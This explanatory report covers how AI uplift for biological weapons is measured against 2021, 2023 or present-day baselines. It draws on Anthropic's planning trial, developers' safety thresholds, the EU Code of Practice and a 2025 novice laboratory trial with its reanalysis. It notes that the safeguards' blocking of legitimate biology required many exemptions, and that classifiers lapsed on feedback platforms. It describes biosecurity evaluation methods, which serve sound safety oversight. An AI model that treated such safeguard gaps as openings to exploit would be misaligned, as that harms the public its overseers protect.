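# Measuring AI uplift against present or future technology

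## What an uplift evaluation measures and how time enters it

An uplift evaluation tests how much an AI system adds to a person's ability to do something harmful. Many published evaluations concern biological weapons, and most test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a new model and how heavily to guard it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that state laws in New York and California provide for public reporting on them.

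Measured uplift depends on what else the person could have used. Someone with a library card and someone with a search engine gain different amounts from the same chatbot. The alternatives keep changing as DNA gets cheaper to order, laboratory equipment improves, and better AI models come out. An evaluation run today measures uplift with today's technology, but a decision based on it may stand for years. People disagree about whether evaluators should therefore count technologies that do not exist yet or that hardly anyone can buy, partly because they use the main terms differently.

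### Uplift, baseline and risk

Uplift is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is the tools and information that evaluators assume the person has without that system. The word usually has this meaning in arguments about weapons, but some organizations use it differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at the policy institute RAND count any gain in human performance as uplift, while the UK AI Safety Institute ties the word to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI has used it for the change from one version of a model to the next, with no human in the comparison.

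Risk depends not only on people's ability to cause harm but also on how many try and how much damage follows. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, and absolute risk as the total. In an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1.0% without a given model and 1.2% with it. The marginal risk is then 0.2 percentage points and the absolute risk is 1.2%. Marginal risk is generally easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little historical data for estimating a total, but a comparison can still be informative when both totals are uncertain.

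*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cautions that increases in risk should be stated in absolute numbers, not as percentages of the baseline. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is a much larger harm than a 5% rise in shark deaths. The same caution applies to uplift results, which are often reported as ratios.

The word "marginal" also leaves the baseline unspecified. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The same model can look alarming when compared with the pre-AI baseline but harmless when compared with the post-AI baseline.

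A person with a perfect plan still needs to obtain materials and equipment and do the physical work. An enabling technology is a tool or service, other than the AI model, that a person needs to act on the model's output. DNA synthesis is the standard example. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that cheaper synthesis, standardized reagent kits and easy access to common laboratory machines may have weakened material barriers that used to protect the public unintentionally. If that is right, the same written advice is more useful to an attacker now than it was ten years ago.

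### Anthropic's planning trial

The usual design of an uplift study comes from medicine. Researchers recruit volunteers, divide them into groups, preferably at random, and set them all the same task. One group has the AI system and the control group does not. Graders score the work, and if the groups were otherwise alike, the difference between their average scores is what the AI system added on that task. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so the task is always a stand-in, such as a written plan or a harmless laboratory procedure. They also can't hide from volunteers who has the chatbot, as they could hide who gets the real pill in a drug trial, so some of the difference may come from volunteers' expectations of the chatbot.

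Anthropic described one such trial in the technical report it published with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the others had the internet and a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% (±13 points), the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13 points).

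Anthropic expressed the result as a ratio:

uplift = score with AI ÷ score without AI = 63% ÷ 25% ≈ 2.5

The reported figure was 2.53, presumably because Anthropic divided the averages before rounding them. (*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same ratio for such studies generally, though it becomes infinite when the control group scores zero.) Anthropic's analysis held that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk at an acceptable level and that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic still considered 2.53 uncomfortably close to the threshold. It could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons, so it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards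 as a precaution.

These groups are too small for the ratio's second decimal to be reliable. If the control group had averaged 22.5%, the ratio would have been exactly 2.8. That is a shift of only 2.5 points, about a fifth of the stated margin.

If the control group had worked with better tools and averaged 40% (an invented figure, unlike the 63%), the uplift would drop to 63 ÷ 40, or about 1.6. That is close to the 1.53 that Anthropic gave for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The uplift would fall only because people without the model did better, while the model and the quality of the plans written with it stayed the same.

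A stronger baseline also lowers the highest possible ratio. Against a control group at 40%, a perfect score gives an uplift of 2.5, so no model could reach the alarm level of 2.8. In the actual trial, a perfect score would have given 4, so the level of 5 was also impossible to reach. Hands-on studies have the same problem. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the volunteers without AI mostly completed the procedure, so an AI system could add little.

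### The baseline year, the day of the test and the day of use

Anthropic said it measured success in this domain against what people could achieve with "tools available in 2023". But the volunteers did not do their work in 2023, and anyone who kept a plan Claude had helped write could act on it in a later year. A single uplift figure therefore involves the year of the baseline, the day of the test and the day somebody uses the output.

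It is hard to test against a baseline from an earlier year. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition, which is the comparison group inside a study, from the baseline, which is the reference point for judging the size of the uplift across studies or over time. Researchers can choose any year as the baseline, but the control group has to use the internet as it is on the day of the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that parts of the internet already look different from the internet of 2023, and that researchers may have to keep the control group away from certain search engines and websites. Volunteers may also use a commercial chatbot at home, whereas control patients in a drug trial probably could not get the drug, as one expert remarked to Paskov and colleagues. Access to newer technology tends to raise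 the control score, so a study with a declared baseline of 2023 will tend to report too little uplift.

There is a gap between the day of the test and the day of use, even if nobody tries to forecast. Anthropic conceded in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that it is hard to infer from evaluation scores how much Claude would help someone through a complex project lasting months. Over those months, prices change, new tools come on sale, and the user gets better at using the AI.

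Developers may also reuse a test result when they assess a newer model. The same report repeated the 2.53 figure in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had not rerun the trial. Anthropic already applied the stricter safeguards to every model at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, so it saved the expensive human trials for weaker models whose status was in doubt. As a result, the figure in a 2026 report described a 2025 model measured against 2023 tools. By the time of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's assessment of novel weapons focused instead on whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

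### Complements and substitutes

The example with the invented 40% omitted the fact that better tools for the control group would normally reach the group with Claude too, and might raise that group's score as well. Uplift would then grow if the new tool complements the AI system's advice, making it more useful, and shrink if the tool substitutes for the advice, making it unnecessary.

In a hypothetical project with two stages, a person must get the plan right and then make the material. The chance of success is the product of the chances of succeeding at each stage. All the numbers in the table are invented.

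| Situation | Right plan, without AI → with AI | Can make the material | Success, without AI → with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10% → 30% | 5% | 0.5% → 1.5% | 3.0 | 1 point |
| Better equipment | 10% → 30% | 50% | 5% → 15% | 3.0 | 10 points |
| Better equipment with built-in guidance | 25% → 30% | 50% | 12.5% → 15% | 1.2 | 2.5 points |

In the second row, the new equipment complements the AI system, which now accounts for ten extra successes per hundred attempts, up from one. The ratio stays at 3.0 because the equipment helps both groups in the same proportion, and a trial that graded only the written plans would show no change. An evaluator who looks only at ratios will miss this kind of complement, so the caution about heart attacks and sharks matters in practice.

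In the third row, the equipment comes with enough guidance that most of the information the AI system provided is no longer needed. The ratio falls to 1.2, which looks reassuring even though the absolute risk for people who never use the AI system has risen from 0.5% to 12.5%.

The same technology may raise or lower the uplift from an AI system. Cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for customers, are an example. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that partial automation and the spread of AI tools may give more people specialised skills whose scarcity used to hinder weapons development. An AI system that can write exact instructions becomes more valuable if the laboratory requires them from customers, but a novice has less need of a chatbot if the laboratory's own software fills in missing details. Experiments would be needed to show which effect is larger, but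 *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reported no known public experiments on people using AI tools to misdirect automated laboratories.

Including future technology in the baseline is not always the cautious choice, because the most obvious substitute for an AI model is the next AI model. A company that expects its competitors to release equally capable models within months could include them in its baseline and find that its own model adds almost no uplift. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves open whether estimates should count competitors' expected systems, but warns that if they did, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

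### Judging by present or by future technology

One argument for measuring uplift against present technology is that the results can be tested. Volunteers can use existing tools, graders can score their work, and a critic who doubts the outcome can repeat the study. Nobody can run such a trial with future tools, so an evaluation of future technology has to rest on forecasts, which are often wrong about both the order in which things arrive and the date. It is hard to predict even which laboratory will lead the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and each briefly topped the rankings. Experts have not agreed on how much novices are held back now by a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing the work, let alone how much they will be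 with equipment nobody has built. Evaluators may also choose, perhaps without noticing, the future that gives the answer they want. False alarms can also hinder useful work. Anthropic's safeguards interfere with legitimate biology often enough that one large life sciences company can draw on up to 10,000 exemptions from them.

One argument for looking ahead is that the decision an evaluation informs concerns future use. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies measure how well people use AI for a task now, when the question in a safety context is often how well they would do over the next few years if the model were launched. Results about present uplift have also become outdated quickly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists three trials published in 2024 that found no statistically significant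 uplift; by 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on a set of computer-based biology tasks. People can also save a model's outputs, so a plan generated today will still be available when a machine it requires first goes on sale. A company can withdraw a model that it hosts itself, but, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses, it cannot effectively withdraw one whose parameters people have already downloaded. Safeguards take time to build, so a company that waits for a clear positive result may not have them ready when it gets one. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under the stricter standard before it was sure that the model required it, and *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that one benefit of starting early was that the company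 could develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them.

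## The baseline year in AI developers' safety policies

Most large AI developers publish a safety policy that names the capabilities they would consider dangerous and the protections they would add once a model had them. The companies wrote these policies voluntarily, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for later regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Each capability threshold needs a baseline, which the company can choose or leave to evaluators. Some developers name a year, while others compare a model with whatever is available when they assess it, so the baseline moves forward without anyone deciding to move it.

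### Comparisons with 2021, with 2023 and with today

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of tools "available in 2021". ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so this baseline is almost literally pre-AI. A company that applies it can't argue that a new model adds little because last year's model was already helpful.

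The frameworks that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta published in early 2025 named no baseline year. Amazon's threshold is uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools and information currently available, expressly including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which a model cannot do if another developer's model also enables it. On a plain reading, all three baselines are post-AI, though only Microsoft made this explicit. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework described a model that could significantly assist an attacker with few resources. It also named no year, so evaluators had to choose the comparison themselves.

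None of these thresholds requires evaluators to assume laboratory equipment or services that are not yet on sale. Google DeepMind did plan "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level, so that a test would give warning if a model might reach that level before the next round of testing. This margin allows for progress in AI between tests, but not for cheaper DNA or better laboratory equipment.

### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

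Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic already treats several of its models as having that ability and applies safeguards to match.

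For novel weapons, the model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier". Anthropic's test is whether a well-resourced team with the model could do the whole job, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic gives hundreds as an example of a small number and says the team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top programmes. It also says that "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with access "only to the best AI models as of 2023".

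Anthropic's example uses a fixed baseline, but the imagined team would have a capable chatbot, which it would not have under OpenAI's 2021 baseline. GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

The wording is recent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, set a different test:

| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps threat actors | Substitutes for scarce specialists |
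| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team |
| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with | Not stated | For example, a world with the best AI models of 2023 |

According to its changelog, Anthropic added the 2023 baseline to the definition of this threshold in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, about three years after the date the baseline refers to. Anthropic had already measured its 2025 planning trial against 2023 tools. Anthropic (2026) explained the change only as a way "to better track the threat model of concern". None of the five changes it lists for version 3.4 concerns this threshold.

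The revision raised the threshold by requiring a model to replace specialists, where significant help used to be enough, and lowered it by no longer requiring the weapon to be far worse than COVID-19. The first change seems to have mattered more so far. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Under the February wording, that finding would have been nearly enough to put the model over the threshold, and the main remaining question would have been how destructive the weapon could be.

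Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, made the same distinction. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company acknowledged that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but held that they do not meet the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepted the replacement of specialists as a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. He also objected more broadly to changing thresholds when a release is pending. Companies were originally supposed to agree in advance to do Y if X happened, and he now expects developers to rewrite X whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, since otherwise nobody could risk making them strict, but he wants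 much stronger evidence before they are relaxed.

### What "currently" refers to

The word "currently" and the year 2023 could set different baselines. Anthropic thinks a well-funded team that wants a new weapon currently lacks the right people more than anything else. But "currently" has no date attached, so a reader in 2028 could take it to mean either 2026 or 2028. Suppose that by 2028 free AI models supply most of the missing expertise and the main obstacle is some material. If "currently" meant 2028, the threshold would describe a barrier that no longer existed, and no new model could cross it by replacing people who were no longer scarce. The footnote prevents this if evaluators follow it, because specialists are still scarce in a world limited to the AI of 2023. However, Anthropic offers that world only as an example, so an evaluator could choose another.

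The footnote also sets a baseline year only for AI. It doesn't specify which DNA suppliers, instruments and laboratory robots the imagined team may use. Presumably they are the ones on sale when the test takes place, in which case the baseline is a situation that never existed, combining 2023 chatbots with a later year's laboratory.

As with uplift in general, better equipment could move a model towards this threshold or away from it. If a machine takes over only a specialist's manual work, a model that supplies the knowledge comes closer to replacing the specialist entirely. But if the machine can do the specialist's whole job, there is no specialist left for the model to replace, no matter how dangerous such teams have become.

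It is also unclear how anyone could test the comparison with 2023 directly. Anthropic relies heavily on experts who work with the model and judge its ideas and strategic sense. An expert asked in 2026 whether a model can do what once took a rare specialist has to remember, or imagine, what a good team could have done with the AI of 2023. MCNAIR agreed that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably stays below the threshold, but noted that some of these evaluations may involve fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. It also found no new automated test for this threshold since late May 2026.

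### The cost of restricting biology

Anthropic had another reason to set its threshold for novel weapons carefully. If a model crosses it, the company plans to extend its strictest protections to more uses of the model, "covering the most likely vectors for this threat". The main protection is a set of classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous content.

In February 2026, those classifiers targeted known weapons. Anthropic said it had not extended them to every use that might matter for novel weapons because doing so "could have serious costs to society" by limiting how much AI could help beneficial life sciences research. It also doubted, without ruling it out, that any way of making the risk from novel weapons very low would pass a cost-benefit test for society as a whole.

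Designing a new weapon draws on much the same skills as ordinary research. Anthropic tested for this danger with tasks that many biologists do for a living, such as engineering harmless organisms and analysing genetic data. A filter that blocked all such work would also block those biologists. A filter for known weapons can be narrower because its developers know what to look for, though it still requires exemptions.

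Some questions are harmless now only because nobody can act on the answers. A developer that wanted to account for future equipment would have to start blocking some of them today. Researchers would lose that help immediately, while the benefit would come later, and only if the equipment arrived and somebody had kept the answers. Some answers may be dangerous enough to justify early restriction, but developers have to make that case for particular uses and particular machines, because the general claim that biology may get easier would justify blocking almost anything.

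### Past progress as a baseline

The same policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research also has a date problem. In version 3.0, Anthropic used the pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline, and a model would reach the threshold if it could produce two years of progress at that pace in one year. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress.

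In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The current version of the policy no longer names specific years. It compares the pace of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and with the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without them over at least three generations of models.

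In July 2026 Anthropic decided that steady AI progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress stayed steady only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened. In that case the tools would be speeding up progress dramatically compared with a world without advanced AI tools, but the pace would be the same as in the past. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might simply continue, and it wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration.

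That choice is defensible for a threshold meant to detect acceleration. For weapons, the company instead asks what a team could do in a world without the newer models. If it judged weapons as it judges research, a model that cancelled the benefit of a new obstacle, such as stricter checks on DNA orders, would look harmless because the overall danger would be the same as before.

### How accepted risk can grow

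In their 2025 paper on pre-AI and post-AI baselines, Alaga and Chen argue that a baseline that moves with the best available models can let each new model look safe while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1.0% with 2023 technology, and each new model raises it by 0.2 percentage points. A developer that may release any model adding less than 0.5 points could then release each one.

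| Model | Yearly chance after release | Added to the best existing model | Added to the 2023 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| B | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| C | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| D | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| E | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |

All five models pass when each is measured against the best existing model, yet by the end the chance of an attack has doubled. Model C fails if it is measured against a 2023 baseline instead. The chance can double even if every developer is honest and careful, because each one correctly reports a small addition to a baseline that includes the previous releases.

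Suppose another company finishes model F, which is as capable as E and no better guarded. F adds nothing over the moving baseline but a full point over the 2023 baseline. A policy that uses the fixed baseline would block F, but attackers could still use E, so blocking F would hardly change the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, draws a similar contrast between holding a model to a fixed historical standard and assessing what it adds at the margin. A fixed standard shows how much uplift has grown since the baseline year. The marginal assessment better shows what one company can achieve by holding back, provided the equivalent model is actually available and as easy to misuse.

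### The developers' reply

Developers use this second consideration to explain why they won't make commitments that hold regardless of what others do. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in early versions of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen, but looked likely enough to prepare for.

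OpenAI had made a similar reservation in April 2025, saying it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risk had changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The argument is right about model F but weaker about model E. Whoever releases the most capable model can't point to an equivalent one, only to the expectation that somebody will build it soon. That expectation appears in Anthropic's policy too. The company promises to delay development as needed if it has both a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This part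 of the policy does take competitors' future models into account, and doing so loosens the commitment.

The leading developer also affects how fast its competitors progress. Anthropic conceded in February that its models may speed up other developers, who can train on Claude's outputs in violation of Anthropic's terms, work out its methods, or attract investment because Anthropic has shown that the business is viable. thezvi adds that rivals push harder when they are behind, and thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI in particular. To the extent that this is true, a leading company that compares its models with its rivals' coming models is using a baseline it has partly influenced. Anthropic replies that it isn't obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall, since it could, for instance, help democracies keep their lead.

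Anthropic sets some conditions on marginal arguments. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and still goes ahead partly because others pose the same risk, it must explain in its Risk Report how its models and protections compare with competitors', how that comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Where the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. These rules would reveal the growth shown in the table without limiting it.

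The choice of baseline has made little difference so far. In February Anthropic rated its risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" both at the margin and in absolute terms, and its risk from novel weapons low on both measures, with substantial uncertainty. By "absolute" it meant the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. This measure helps answer the objection that each company looks only at its own small share of the risk, but it differs from the actual total risk because some developers publish models without comparable safeguards.

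### What developers watch for

The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed for future progress by requiring tests with a sixfold buffer in scale between the models tested and the dangerous level. After a year under the policy, Anthropic found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and admitted that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. The October 2024 version replaced the number with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's performance. Anthropic could not make the buffer reliable even though it covered only the growth of AI models, which is probably easier to forecast than a laboratory technique because developers plan their own training runs.

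In its February 2026 report, Anthropic instead listed what it monitors. It said it would consider any significant change in its threat model for known weapons, such as in how long an attacker needs access to a model, how many potential attackers there are, or how complex the path to a weapon is. The rest of the list concerns Anthropic's defences, including whether anyone has published a reliable way around the classifiers, whether criminals pay more for such methods than Anthropic's reward programme does, and whether customers' credentials have leaked.

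Cheaper or simpler laboratory equipment would come under the complexity of the path, if somebody at Anthropic noticed it. The list does not specify any technology or size of change that would require a review, so a series of small improvements could pass without one. Length of access matters because Anthropic's safeguards assume that a non-expert will need dozens of exchanges over weeks or months, which gives them many chances to interrupt. Anthropic says it is less confident in its protection if a short conversation is enough. Equipment with more of the instructions built in might shorten the conversation.

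Another judgement in the report depends on today's enabling technology without naming a date. Anthropic left nuclear and radiological weapons out of the analysis because a lack of materials limits attackers more than a lack of knowledge, and an AI model supplies knowledge. If the materials became easier to get, the same model would become more useful to such an attacker.

The August report quantified part of the danger from novel weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a 1–10% chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such actors. thezvi thought several of the figures were too low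 and asked whether the chance of success depends on how much help AI provides. It surely depends on both that help and the equipment. A tenfold rise in the chance of success would raise the product tenfold, so an estimate like this needs a date as much as an uplift figure does.

When the August report assessed the risk that AI models might act against their developers' wishes, it covered only present models, including unreleased ones. thezvi would have liked projections for future models too, but he was reluctant to ask for more in a 186-page report.

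The clearest correction in that report concerned existing safeguards, not future technology. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people, mostly vetted by outside vendors, had produced about 133 million exchanges there. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. An evaluator with limited time has to divide it between looking for such gaps and forecasting. In this case, looking for gaps would have improved the February estimate more than any prediction about laboratory equipment.

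### The EU Code of Practice

European rules call for more foresight than the companies' thresholds do. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health and safety, so a developer can't dismiss a harm just because it hasn't happened. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, while Meta declined.

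Signatories sort each serious risk into tiers, usually defined by what a model can do. They include at least one tier that their models have not reached and estimate when they expect to reach it. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to leave a safety margin, which should allow for improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment, tests that understated what the model could do, and the chance that people get around the safeguards. They must also revisit an assessment when later developments seriously undermine the tests behind it.

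The Code doesn't specify a baseline year or the size of the margin. It counts a model's access to tools among the sources of risk, which gives an evaluator a reason to consider laboratory equipment that a model can operate. But its examples of trends worth forecasting are algorithms, computing power, data and energy, all of which go into building AI. A developer could read the duty to allow for foreseeable harm as covering a DNA synthesizer due to go on sale next year, but could also meet the listed requirements by forecasting only its own next model.

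## The 2025 novice laboratory trial and its 2026 reanalysis

Developers' policies depend on evidence of how much a model helps people, and most of that evidence comes from written plans or answers to on-screen questions. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether AI models helped beginners with the physical work of a biology laboratory. People with AI were no more likely to complete the main tasks than people who had only the internet. In November 2026 researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, reviewed the participants' records. They attributed part of the result to the models' mistakes, several of which newer models no longer make.

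### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They were told what to achieve but had to work out for themselves which methods and materials they needed.

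The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. A firewall blocked the other group's access to AI, including the AI summaries in search engines, though four of its members reported using AI occasionally. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial because they resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

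| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

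The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where people with AI also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates on that task was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% with AI against 63% without). But this was one of several comparisons, and leaving out people who quit can unbalance groups that were equal at the start.

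Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence). They put the probability that AI helped at about 86%. When they divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

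### What the result can exclude

The lack of a significant difference does not establish that AI had no effect. The effects reasonably compatible with the data, given by the confidence interval, range from a success ratio of 0.24 to one of 2.62. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, this means that between 1.6% and 17% succeed with it. AI could therefore be a serious hindrance or more than double the number of successful novices, but a fivefold increase is unlikely.

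Chance had a large influence on the result because so few people finished. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they found, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

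The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts before the result was known, and reported the predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median predictions were success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. A 27% success rate would have meant about 21 people in the AI group, but only four succeeded, so the forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish. It is less certain that they overestimated how much AI multiplies success, because their predicted ratio of 2.25 (27 ÷ 12) lies inside the trial's confidence interval.

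About 19 novices in 20 failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a paid place in a working laboratory, the right materials somewhere in the inventory and AI models without their usual filters. An attacker's task would be harder in some ways, because he would also have to obtain the laboratory and the materials, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some of the tasks. But participants had to stop after 39 sessions and were not allowed to study at home, while an attacker could keep working and studying for as long as he liked.

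### Where the AI group went wrong

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported the reanalysis in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* on 6 November 2026. They looked closely at DNA assembly, the one task at which the AI group had done slightly worse. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way to join them. They could do all of this on a computer, so one would expect a language model to be most useful at this stage.

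In the original analysis, the models seemed to have helped people choose materials. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 had apparently requested the right ones. Only 12 of the group went on to succeed, which suggested that most people had failed because they lacked manual skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA that included the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 participants used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right combination but the wrong method.

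| People in the AI group | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a method that could work | not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those who had chosen correctly | 21% | 41% |

Just over half of the people who requested materials chose ones that could not have worked in their final attempt, however skilled they were. Of the 29 whose choices could have worked, 17 still failed. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate in the hands-on part "could be as high as 41%". The caution is justified, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, in which case the others would have done worse than 41% even with the right materials.

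If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, the AI group would have had roughly 25 successes instead of 12. Its success rate on this task would have been 32%, about 1.8 times the internet group's 18%. But the main outcome also required people to produce the virus, which only 18% of the AI group did. Even perfect advice about DNA could not have raised the AI group's main result above that level, and would probably have left it well below.

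The internet group made mistakes too. Hong and colleagues reported that people with AI asked for their first materials sooner but asked for the right ones at about the same rate as people without it. That comparison uses the original counting method, so it may not be exact. Still, it suggests that the models failed to give help they might have given, more than that they misled people who would otherwise have chosen well.

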